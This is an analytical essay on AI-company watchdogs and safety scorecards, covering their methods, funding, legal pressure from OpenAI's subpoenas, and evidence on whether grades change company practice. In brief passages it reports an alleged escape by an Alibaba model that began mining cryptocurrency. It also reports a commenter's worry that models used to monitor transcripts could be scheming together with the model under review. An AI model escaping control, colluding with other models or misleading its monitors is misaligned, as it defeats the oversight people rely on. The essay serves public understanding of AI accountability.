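Like Akash, a supporter of AI Lab Watch had doubts about Stein-Perlman's circle. The supporter wrote that others often accused people worried about AI risk of favoring Anthropic for social reasons, and that the accusation had some merit. The supporter hoped the site would help by giving people specific differences between the companies to point to.

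The scores are weak evidence of favoritism at most. Anthropic came first overall in July 2025, but Google DeepMind beat it in three of the seven categories: scheming, extreme security and planning. Anthropic scored 3% in two of them, which would be unlikely if the ratings were meant to flatter it.

Anthropic leads OpenAI by only one point in SaferAI's ranking and came fourth in the 2025 Transparency Index. Its lead is clearest on AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index, which both particularly emphasize catastrophic risk. Either the graders of those two projects favor Anthropic, or Anthropic does better on the criteria they consider important. Comparing scores on individual criteria is a better way to tell than comparing ranks.

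### When watchdogs share evidence

Agreement between watchdogs means less if they share evidence, and the AI Safety Index draws on other groups' work in four of its six domains:

| Domain | Whose work the Institute uses | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | SaferAI | Indicators and underlying evidence |
| Existential safety | AI Lab Watch | List of published safety research |
| Governance and accountability | The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit | Help with research on companies' whistleblowing policies |
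| Current harms | Stanford CRFM, the Center for AI Safety and TrustLLM | Benchmark results |

Stanford CRFM also runs the Transparency Index, so the Institute has used work from all three of the other main projects or their organizers. Stelling and colleagues also cite AI Lab Watch as their source for saying that Grok 4 exceeded the danger thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The projects' contributors also overlap, since Stein-Perlman worked on the 2023 rapid review, which likewise ranked Anthropic first.

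This sharing is sensible, because small groups would otherwise each have to collect the same documents, and the Institute acknowledges the sharing openly. But it makes shared mistakes more likely. Suppose two watchdogs each misread one commitment in ten. If they work separately and their mistakes are unrelated, both will misread the same commitment in about one case in a hundred. If the second starts from the first's evidence and catches only half of the mistakes, both will be wrong in about five cases in a hundred.

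SaferAI and the Institute's panel agree closely on safety frameworks. Of the five companies both have assessed, SaferAI ranks Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI. The panel's July 2026 grades give the same order, except that Google DeepMind is ahead of Meta.

The one difference is more informative than the agreement because it indicates that the reviewers made their own judgments and didn't just repeat SaferAI's. They praised Google DeepMind for how it matches security levels to risks, and thought Meta's framework inadequate on chemical and biological dangers. But some of the frameworks had changed between the two assessments, so the swap doesn't necessarily mean that the graders disagreed about the same text.

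### Audits with inside access

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that, without independent audits, outsiders can't tell a company with good practices and sparse documents from one that makes detailed promises and breaks them. An auditor with access to internal records could tell them apart. SaferAI therefore gives credit on some criteria to companies that let third parties check their practices, even if their public commitments are less firm.

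The January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale of assurance levels for audits. The levels run from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks designed to hold up even if someone is trying to deceive the auditors. Readers can use the level to judge how much an audit can establish, which they couldn't do if told only that a company had "passed". The watchdogs' ratings are not audits in the paper's sense, because they rely almost entirely on public information.

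Auditors gain access partly by giving up independence, since the company usually chooses and pays them. The Institute's reviewers found this problem in existing outside testing. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer testers money, and other companies disclose little about how independent their testers are or whether they can publish freely. A tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient that a watchdog taking no money from the company doesn't have. Paid tests can still be worthwhile, and someone has to fund skilled testing because it is expensive.

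The timing of access also matters. OpenAI told the Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use." Even an excellent test completed that late cannot prevent harm from the model's earlier use inside the company.

Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know what the standards require.

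The agreement also leaves out Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, four of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index. Watchdogs could start grading the audits of the companies it does cover by asking who chose the auditor, who paid, which records the auditor saw, and whether the company could stop the auditor from publishing the results.

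## Money, labor and outside pressure on small watchdogs

### One person's scorecard

When Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in April 2024, it had no funding and took up most of his time. Michael Keenan did most of the web development, and Stein-Perlman did nearly everything else. In the announcement, he asked for collaborators, volunteers, an organization to adopt the project, and a job offer.

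Readers were glad that somebody had finally made it. One wrote that people had talked about the idea for a while, but nobody had wanted to take the trouble to build it. Another mentioned that SaferAI had planned to launch its own ratings that April. Those ratings came out in October.

The site's main weakness was that few people saw it. A reader suggested publishing a second, much simpler version that people could share, like the election scorecards of an Australian animal-welfare group. Stein-Perlman replied that simplicity wouldn't be enough without a credible organization, recognized experts and ideally a set process for scoring. He thought his own site would still have little attention even if it got a thousand times more, so it was probably better to wait for a project in a stronger position. Another reader thought he should instead find an institution and improve what he had.

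He was right that such a project would soon appear, but the AI Safety Index didn't really replace AI Lab Watch. The Index comes out twice a year, while Stein-Perlman could respond to a new document within a week or two. According to Reletter's listing of his newsletter, *AI Lab Watch*, he did this in summer 2025 for the launch of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and for xAI's safety framework, which he called "dreadful."

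Stein-Perlman covered a lot for one person in his newsletter *AI Lab Watch*. In 2024 he wrote about Anthropic's legal structure, companies' broken and unbroken commitments, their tests for dangerous capabilities and their lobbying. The newsletter's archive then shows no posts between November 4, 2024 and April 18, 2025. He may have spent part of that gap on the rebuilt scorecard, which came out in May.

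He launched his second site, AI Safety Claims, around the same time. He wrote in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* that the site was, as far as he knew, almost the only analysis of companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. He planned to add much more in June and, tentatively, to cover safeguards. He had found no institution to share the work and now had two sites and a newsletter to maintain.

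All of them stopped in September 2025. The last issue of the newsletter, *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), is an ordinary summary of how companies lobby on AI laws, with no farewell or explanation. Stein-Perlman's forum profile now describes his work as "prioritization research for longtermist philanthropy", which means studying what donors concerned with the long-term future should fund. He lists AI Lab Watch as past work without saying why he left.

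He may have ended the project for lack of money, or because he thought the new work was more useful. He had said from the start that he might drop the site, and he had no colleague to continue it. The Future of Life Institute began extending one small part of it, his list of safety research, for its own use, but the scores on AI Lab Watch have been going out of date since the project ended.

### How much work a rating takes

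The other projects divide the work among more people, but there is also more of it. The number of judgments grows with both the number of companies and the number of indicators, as these calculations from the published figures show:

| Rating | Size | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency Index, December 2025 | 13 companies, 100 indicators, two scorers | 2,600 scores |
| Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments | 16 companies, 30 indicators, two scorers | 960 scores |
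| Stelling and colleagues' study for SaferAI | 12 companies, 65 criteria | 780 scores, each with a quotation and a reason |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | 9 companies, 37 indicators | 333 entries of evidence, before the panel starts grading |

The 2025 Transparency Index took its team about a year. After the two scorers finished, they still disagreed on roughly 138 of the 1,300 items, and the team then had to discuss the drafts with the companies. The explanations in the SaferAI study come to more than 100,000 words, or at least 128 words per score. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take almost seven hours, and writing them must have taken far longer.

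The Future of Life Institute's staff work faster. For the July 2026 edition, they finished collecting evidence less than eight weeks after the date of the rankings they used to choose the companies. One more company would have added 37 entries to that edition, and one more indicator would have added nine. Covering more companies therefore takes a lot of work when a project has many indicators, and a small team has to choose between a long list of companies and a detailed rubric.

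A watchdog can also pass some of the work to the companies. In 2024 the companies wrote their own reports, so the Transparency Index team didn't have to do the first search on 1,400 items. In 2025 six companies didn't write reports, and the team had to research their 600 items itself.

Open companies also make more work for the people who assess them. In July 2025 Stein-Perlman said he wrote very little criticism of xAI and Meta because they did so little on safety that he had less to write about. He thought this was a sign that they were worse. A scorecard with a fixed list of questions is better at covering such companies than a newsletter, because a company that publishes nothing still scores zero on every question.

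### Handing the search to AI agents

The Transparency Index team's trial of an AI agent, a program that can search websites and documents by itself, gives some idea of how much of this work software could take over. On those 600 items, researchers working alone would have missed something relevant about 78 times, and the agent alone about 48 times.

The agent did better on those numbers, which don't count its false finds. Because of the false finds, the researchers had to check everything it returned, so the agent made the search more complete without clearly saving the team any time. Skipping the checks would save time, but each false find could then give a company a point it hadn't earned, and the company would have little reason to complain.

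A small team could still use an agent for the websites, where it helped most, and have people read the long technical documents. The trial took place in 2025, and newer agents would probably miss less and return fewer false finds.

Even with a very good agent, cost would remain a problem, at least for large investigations. METR's bill for AI help with the Hugging Face incident was roughly $400,000, far more than an unfunded project could afford. Searching public websites for a scorecard should cost much less.

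Another problem is that some of the best agents come from companies that the watchdogs grade. In a discussion that appears on Stein-Perlman's forum profile, a commenter objected that METR had to analyze the transcripts with the same model responsible for some of the bad behavior. The commenter thought this might be fine for now but would fail if the models were really scheming together. A rating based on public documents is less vulnerable to this. An agent might still rate its own developer too generously, so a careful watchdog could run agents from two rival companies and compare the results.

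### Who pays

The Future of Life Institute has the most visible wealth of the four main projects. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency then worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Elon Musk had given it $10 million for research grants in 2015. The Institute now grades Musk's company xAI, and gave it an F in July 2026 despite the gift. Because the Institute has its own money, it can pay staff to produce an edition every six months even if a grantmaker dislikes the last one.

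The Transparency Index team is largely made up of academics, so universities presumably pay for much of their time. The work also brings them journal publications, which help an academic career in a way that updating a website doesn't. This arrangement may be one reason the Index has survived for three editions, but it suits an irregular schedule better than constant maintenance. SaferAI, a nonprofit, combines its ratings with other work, such as helping G42 with its framework.

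A watchdog without an endowment or a university behind it needs donors, and there are few of them. Akash argued in 2024 that AI companies and Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, held a very large share of the money in AI safety. He also thought Open Philanthropy's strategy mostly fit the companies' interests. He noticed a clear change in how people talked about the companies and Open Philanthropy when money became tighter. Stein-Perlman replied that he was pretty sure Open Philanthropy liked good criticism of AI companies, though he wouldn't comment on how others perceived it.

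Both could be right. A funder may sincerely welcome criticism while applicants, who can't be sure of that, tone theirs down. The effect would be hard to detect from outside, since it would consist mostly of things people decided not to publish.

How a watchdog is funded matters as well as who funds it. In another forum discussion, a commenter complained that nonprofits usually get only enough to cover their planned costs, however effective they are. A watchdog funded this way can publish its next scorecard but has little in reserve when a key employee leaves or a legal bill arrives.

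### What attention, access and careers reward

Journalists and the public respond to simple results such as a "C+", which fits in a headline. But a company needs to know why its framework earned 25% on one criterion in order to improve, and a skeptic needs the same explanation to check the score. One reader wanted AI Lab Watch to publish two versions, a sensible solution that the larger watchdogs have more or less adopted. The Future of Life Institute publishes a one-page scorecard and a long report, and SaferAI publishes a percentage on top of its 100,000 words. One person can do this too, but it takes time away from research.

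Relying on a company for access creates a harder conflict of interest. A company that cooperates can supply evidence that outsiders could not find, but it can stop cooperating after a harsh result. An auditor who wants access again therefore has a reason to phrase findings gently, and perhaps to leave some questions unasked.

The METR investigation shows both sides of this. In the discussions on Stein-Perlman's profile, one commenter called the investigation a great win for people who work with the companies, and credited the good relationship that METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had kept up with OpenAI. The commenter contrasted this with Alibaba's handling of an alleged escape by one of its models, which reportedly began mining cryptocurrency. The commenter said Alibaba put a few sentences about it in a long research paper, then posted a reassuring tweet that contradicted the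 paper, and never shared more.

A more critical commenter was glad that OpenAI had allowed the investigation but thought it was much too narrow. The investigators could look only at activity between July 7 and July 13, although the activity had started earlier and continued later. They could answer only seven listed questions, which did not include whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern. They also had no access to the model responsible for 95% of the activity.

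These restrictions gave OpenAI a lot of control over what METR could find. They don't show that METR was lenient with OpenAI, because an investigator can be strict within limits a company sets. The first commenter is probably still right that the result was better than Alibaba's near silence, provided readers learn about the limits along with the findings.

Watchdogs that grade public documents are in a safer position than auditors. If a company refuses to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, the Institute can still grade the company and count the refusal against it, although the Institute learns less. A project that depends on cooperation for most of its evidence, as the Transparency Index did in 2024, would have more to lose from offending the companies.

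Career hopes can also discourage criticism. Akash argued that many people who enter AI safety hope to work at an AI company one day, attracted by high salaries, prestige and the chance to influence the most important projects. They expect that a reputation for criticizing the companies would keep them from being hired, so strong public criticism comes mainly from people who have given up on working there. Akash found it easier to criticize the companies after spending time in London and Washington, where fewer people had close ties to them.

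Stein-Perlman agreed in part. He wrote that people often don't criticize the companies publicly because they worry about the effects on themselves, their organizations or their associates. But he disliked the word "criticism" and preferred "evaluation", since noticing what companies do well is often helpful too. Senior people in AI safety had given him overwhelmingly positive feedback on AI Lab Watch, though he acknowledged that those who disliked it might not have told him.

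His distinction between evaluation and criticism is good and somewhat weakens Akash's argument. A fair scorecard helps the company at the top, so at least one employer may like its author more. But some company has to rank last, and AI companies also pay for the skills that make a good grader, such as reading a model's test results closely.

AI developers also attract people for reasons other than pay. In a more recent exchange on Stein-Perlman's profile, someone said they wanted to tell the world whether AI was about to start improving itself rapidly, and thought they could study this better at OpenAI. Stein-Perlman was surprised and named METR and two other outside groups as good places for such work. Employees can indeed see things that outsiders can't, but they may not be free to publish what they see.

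### OpenAI's subpoenas

Several nonprofits faced more direct pressure in 2025, when OpenAI used its legal fight with Musk, a co-founder who is now a competitor, to subpoena groups that had criticized it. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and it can be sent to people or groups that aren't part of the lawsuit. At least seven nonprofits received one, according to an NBC News count cited by Landymore in Futurism.

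One of them was Encode, whose leader, Revanur, is a reviewer for the AI Safety Index. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, had worked on SB 53, the California law on safety frameworks. In his account, which TheZvi reproduces in *OpenAI #15*, a sheriff's deputy came to his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner and handed him the subpoena. The subpoena covered documents about any role Musk had in founding Encode, and communications between Musk, Encode and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Musk had reportedly tried to bring Zuckerberg into a bid to take over OpenAI that February.

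Calvin said no such documents existed. He waited until California's governor had signed SB 53 to tell the story publicly, because he hadn't wanted to distract from the bill.

OpenAI also subpoenaed The Midas Project, which had graded companies on their Seoul promises. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI demanded all of the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said he would happily have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him.

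Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin and that having a sheriff deliver a subpoena was standard procedure, The Decoder reports. He said the subpoena was meant to uncover possible conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. Kwon also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, and said it had only submitted comments on harmonizing the bill with other standards. TheZvi, who is very critical of OpenAI, thought Kwon's defense had made things worse.

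Some people who followed the bill disagreed with Kwon about OpenAI's position. The last AI Lab Watch newsletter, *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, had listed OpenAI as an opponent of SB 53 and called its letter about the bill "wrong/deceitful." The disagreement may be partly about what counts as opposition, since a company can object to a bill by asking that other rules take precedence over it.

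OpenAI could legitimately ask whether a competitor was secretly paying for criticism of it. The answer could have mattered in the lawsuit, and the public would have wanted to know too. Watchdogs ask companies much the same thing about their outside testers. OpenAI's questions to Encode about Musk and Zuckerberg mostly fit this purpose, but its demand to the Midas Project went much further, covering the group's conversations with journalists and former employees. A list of donors would have been enough to show whether Musk was paying.

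A watchdog most needs to protect its conversations with former employees, who are among the few people who can say whether a company follows its own policies. Johnston told an interviewer, in a passage Landymore quotes, that OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee his group had spoken to. If former employees expect the company to read their messages later, some won't send any, even if no court ever enforces the demand for them.

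In *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, Hayden Field of The Verge reported that Johnston had so far avoided handing over everything OpenAI asked for. But when he tried to buy legal insurance after the subpoena, every insurer turned him down, and at least one explicitly cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. The subpoena "kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field, and he called that another way of constraining speech.

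None of the subpoenas in these accounts is tied to a particular grade. Encode and the Midas Project were campaigning as well as monitoring, and OpenAI said it wanted to know who was behind the campaigns. But a subpoena places the same burden on a small organization whatever the motive. Groups planning to grade companies will find insurance easier to get before a dispute than after one. A watchdog that relies on published documents also has fewer confidential messages to defend, although it gives up the evidence that insiders could provide.

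AI Lab Watch would have been especially vulnerable to a subpoena. Stein-Perlman relied mostly on public information, but he also corresponded with companies' employees. He launched the site without incorporating it, so a subpoena about the scorecard would have gone to him personally.

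## Whether grades change what companies do

Watchdogs can't force a company to do anything. They hope that a journalist, job candidate, customer or lawmaker will react to a bad grade, and that the company will improve to keep that person's goodwill. The evidence that this happens is uneven.

### From a grade to a decision

Grades reach the press. When the December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index came out, the Fortune article *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI in its headline for their grades on existential safety. All three got an F in that domain, and did so again in July 2026. Meta's overall score rose, but xAI's and DeepSeek's fell by about half. Bad publicity evidently didn't have a consistent effect within six months.

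Other coverage was about the whole industry. The main point of *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'* (Davies, 2025) was that no tech firm had a safety plan for superintelligence. A story like that may help the case for regulation, but it gives a single company little reason to improve, because its rivals look just as bad.

Companies have said little in public about their grades. Mistral, which came last in July 2026, told Axios that the grading method penalized open models, and its quoted statement didn't mention any planned change. Max Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions." He may know this from people at the companies, but he chairs the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the grades, and Axios didn't report a specific decision that changed.

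In 2024 some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part in the Transparency Index because customers had asked how transparent their products were. Others said they already told customers more than they could tell the public. These developers can satisfy their customers without publishing anything, so customer demand needn't raise their scores.

The evidence on whether grades influence recruits is the weakest. Bommasani and colleagues expect the Index to help employees who already want more openness argue for it inside their companies. This is plausible, but it is only a prediction. Even if a highly graded company attracted more safety researchers, they might have come because of the work that earned the grade, and might have joined even if the grade had never been published.

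Ratings may influence companies most through lawmakers. According to Wan and colleagues, policymakers drew on the first Transparency Index for the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and for a bill in the US Congress. The researchers are describing their own influence, but if they are right, a rating can eventually affect even a company that ignores it.

The most direct study of an index's influence comes from outside AI. Bommasani and colleagues describe research by Kogen (2022) on the 2018 Ranking Digital Rights Index, which ranked 26 large technology and communications companies on free expression and privacy. Kogen read the organization's internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, among others, and concluded that the ranking had clear influence. Interviews can reveal arguments inside a company that don't show up in its scores. But the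 companies that agree to talk are probably the more responsive ones, and campaigners have reason to believe their campaigns work.

### What companies disclosed in 2024

The best evidence of a direct effect on AI companies comes from the 2024 Transparency Index. Fourteen developers disclosed 233 pieces of information that had not been public, or 16.6 each on average, and all eight that had also been graded in 2023 raised their scores.

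Some of this information was substantial. AI21 Labs released its first model card for Jurassic-2. Writer disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitting the equivalent of 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool wasn't accurate enough. So many companies probably wouldn't have published such details within a few months if nobody had asked.

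Disclosures made for an index are nevertheless weak evidence of lasting change. A company can disclose information one year without changing how it works, then withhold it the next. AI21 Labs, which gained the most in 2024, disclosed the computing power, energy (570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours) and carbon emissions behind its model that year, but disclosed none of the three in 2025.

Companies were also selective about what they disclosed. The eight developers graded twice improved on almost every topic, but scores for access to training data fell from 20% to 7%. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the drop to legal risk, since the data might contain copyrighted or private material. Scores on data labor rose from 17% to 50%, largely because several companies stated that they used no outside data workers, which is useful to know but doesn't improve conditions for any worker.

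Wan and colleagues report that some companies set up internal processes to prepare their 2024 reports. Those processes may have outlasted that edition at some companies, but only half as many companies wrote reports for the next one.

### The face-recognition audit

A study of face-recognition software provides better evidence that public criticism can change a product. In 2017 researchers tested systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, a Chinese company, and found that they performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others. The researchers named the companies when they published the results. A year later, Raji and Buolamwini tested the three systems again and added two more, from Amazon and Kairos. They published this follow-up in 2019.

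According to a summary by Bommasani and colleagues, the three named systems had considerably reduced their disparities. The two new systems had large disparities, comparable to those of the named systems in 2017.

Amazon and Kairos serve as a control group. If face recognition had been getting fairer everywhere, their systems should have improved too. The first audit therefore probably caused at least part of the improvement. But two companies make a small control group, and nobody assigned companies to the groups at random, so IBM and Microsoft might have fixed the problem sooner than Amazon even without the audit.

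The audit also differed from ratings of AI developers in ways that probably made it more effective. The researchers ran the software themselves, so a company couldn't get a better result by writing a better document. They also found a specific defect that engineers could fix without delaying a product or giving up a market, and few indicators in the AI ratings identify problems of that kind.

Bommasani and colleagues made a similar comparison for the Transparency Index. If being graded in 2023 had made companies more open, the eight developers graded that year should have outscored the six newcomers in 2024. They did, but only by about one point over the newcomers' average of 57.5.

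This result is only weak evidence against the Index having an effect. All the newcomers had volunteered, so they were probably more open than a typical company, and four of the six had released their models' weights, which developers with higher scores tend to do. They could also read the 2023 indicators beforehand, so the Index may have influenced them too. The comparison doesn't rule out an effect, but it doesn't support one as the face-recognition study does.

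### Asking for whistleblowing policies

The AI Safety Index allows a different test because the Institute tells companies what to do next. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed improvements that it thought would take "relatively modest effort." One was for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish full whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had. The following table compares several requests with the record in the July 2026 edition:

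| Company | Request in July 2025 | Situation in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publish a full whistleblowing policy | Public policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Google DeepMind | Publish a full whistleblowing policy | Not public; shared details in the survey |
| Meta | Publish a full whistleblowing policy | Only its harassment policy is public; shared details in the survey |
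| xAI | Publish a full whistleblowing policy | Not public |
| xAI | Strengthen its draft safety framework | Final version published in August 2025 |
| Z.ai | Publish the safety framework it promised in Seoul | None |
| DeepSeek | Publish a safety framework | None |

Two of the seven requests led to a new document, and both documents have shortcomings. xAI's final framework came out about five weeks after the request and set quantitative thresholds, but it covered a narrow range of risks and didn't specify which safeguards would apply if a model crossed a threshold. Anthropic's policy covers only some kinds of misconduct, and the company handles the others under unpublished policies.

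The Index can't have caused OpenAI to publish its whistleblowing policy. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI published it in October 2024, two months before the Index's first edition. Earlier that year, insiders had complained that the company's nondisclosure agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators.

Anthropic is the most promising example of the Index changing what a company does. In its survey answers for the December 2025 edition, Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that its policy wasn't public but that it expected to share more soon. Anthropic published the policy later that month.

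But the Institute wasn't alone in asking. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), describes the group's campaign for the same thing, launched in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories, including former employees of AI companies. AIWI also helped the Institute research these policies, so even someone inside Anthropic might struggle to say which request had mattered.

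Other companies were less receptive. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, but he wouldn't name the company. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, didn't answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish their policies.

### What California's law explains

AIWI credits Anthropic with being the first AI company to publish such a policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. This is only partly convincing, because California's governor had signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect on January 1, 2026, two weeks after AIWI's article. Anthropic released *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) the day after the article appeared.

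According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires an anonymous internal channel for their concerns. The law may explain why Anthropic was working on its whistleblowing policy that autumn, but it doesn't fully explain why the company let outsiders read it, because these provisions don't require companies to publish their policies.

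The law's influence is easier to see at Meta. In April 2026, Meta's new safety framework promised a way for staff to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk. SB 53 contains the same phrase, so Meta's lawyers were almost certainly working from the statute, regardless of their view of the Index.

OpenAI revised its whistleblowing policy on January 12, 2026. In the next edition, its score for telling whistleblowers within three months what had happened to their reports rose from 0 to 10 out of 10. SB 53 requires monthly updates to whistleblowers, so the law is again the simplest explanation.

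The pattern of which companies publish safety frameworks also fits the law better than it fits the grades. The five that have one, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are all American-owned. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have none, although the Institute grades them on the same indicators. But all five American frameworks are older than SB 53, so the law can't be why they exist. It more likely explains why companies keep updating them. The Institute connects the latest updates to approaching deadlines in the US and Europe.

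Companies' frameworks may also influence the law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A watchdog that persuaded a company to write a better framework could therefore have influenced what lawmakers later required of other companies as well.

The effect of grades is easier to isolate in practices that the Institute grades but these laws don't seem to require. For example, the Institute checks whether companies measure how well their whistleblowing systems work, including how often whistleblowers suffer retaliation. Every company scored zero on this in both December 2025 and July 2026. Most danger thresholds also remained qualitative, even though the Institute has repeatedly asked for measurable ones.

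### Better scores on paper

A company can raise its score by changing what it writes and leaving its practice alone. The Institute's analysis of whistleblowing policies has 29 items, each worth up to 10 points. These are the average scores in two editions, from the Future of Life Institute reports:

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 |
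| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Meta answered the survey for the first time, and its score more than doubled. Its score on provisions specific to AI safety rose from 0 to 8. But Meta told the Institute that it was still developing its protocols on AI risks, so it may have earned some of those points for protections that staff couldn't use yet. It was also still enforcing its agreement against criticizing the company.

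The Institute grades each company's track record separately, which limits how much better wording alone can raise a grade. Meta's governance grade rose only from D to D+, which seems about right, since its text improved but its conduct stayed the same.

Publishing a policy can also reveal weaknesses that a survey answer didn't show. Anthropic's mark for protecting staff who go to the press as a last resort fell from 10 to 0 after the company published its policy. The earlier mark relied on Anthropic's own description. Either the published text doesn't contain that protection, or the Institute's staff read it more strictly. One benefit of publication is that outsiders can now check the text.

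AIWI warns that a company can score highly for transparency about its policy even if the policy is poor. That could do harm if a good score persuades an employee to trust a bad reporting channel. AIWI cites US Securities and Exchange Commission figures showing that 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. Most people report internally first anyway, including 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021, so the 95% figure makes internal reporting look more dangerous than it is. It still gives employees a good reason to want evidence that a channel is safe before they use it.

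The Transparency Index has had similar problems. In 2024 a company could earn a point on some indicators by stating that it didn't share the information. Each company also chose which of its models the team would grade, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that it could have picked the most transparent one. Companies tended to earn the easiest points on each topic. Twelve of the 14 described their models' risks, but only five had tested for unintentional harm and four for deliberate misuse.

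### The promise to pause

Watchdogs have had the least success where a good grade would require a company to give up a lot. The clearest example is the promise to stop development if a model becomes too dangerous. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability.

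Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the new version replaced the fixed trigger with more flexible responses. One executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." Under the version in force that April, Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by comparing its risks with those of competitors. If that comparison plays a major role, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision.

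The 2026 reviewers found similar retreats at three other companies:

- OpenAI's framework, updated in April 2025, allows it to adjust its safeguards in response to what competitors release. It must say so publicly, must not increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must keep its safeguards more protective than the competitors'.
- Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
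- Meta had also weakened its commitments to pause.

The panel criticized all four companies, but their grades for safety frameworks barely reflect it:

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |

Anthropic and Meta both got better grades in the edition that criticized them for retreating. The reviewers found Anthropic's framework the most detailed and noted that it included outside reviews, and they thought Meta's described possible threats well. But because the whole domain gets a single letter grade, extra detail can make up for a dropped promise. Anthropic's leaders would have been wrong to fear that dropping the pledge would lower the company's grade. A separate published score for keeping earlier commitments would at least make a dropped pledge visible in the grades.

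Companies have also given up practices for which the Institute praised them. In July 2025 it credited Anthropic with running the only trials with human participants to test whether a model increased biological risks, and praised it for not training on user data. By December, Anthropic's latest risk assessment included no such trial, and the company had moved toward training on users' conversations by default. In July 2026 the Institute reported that none of the nine companies had run such trials on the flagship models it graded. Anthropic's grade for risk assessment had gone from C+ to B and back to C+, so the missing trial didn't clearly lower its grade.

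Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies behave this way because they want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one. This would explain why companies do the easy things that watchdogs ask for and skip the harder ones. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, finished in the middle of the 2025 Transparency Index, with scores from 31 to 46. But the ranking alone is weak evidence for the explanation, because DeepSeek and Alibaba also finished in the middle without writing reports, and Meta let its score fall by 29 points in a year.

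A pause is harder still because what a company loses by pausing depends on what its rivals do. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, their support was conditional on several well-resourced companies, including ones in the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None of the companies offered to go first. The Institute's panel wants each company to promise to stop regardless of its competitors, but a company that did so could lose its lead in exchange for a better grade. A law that also bound its rivals would remove much of that risk.
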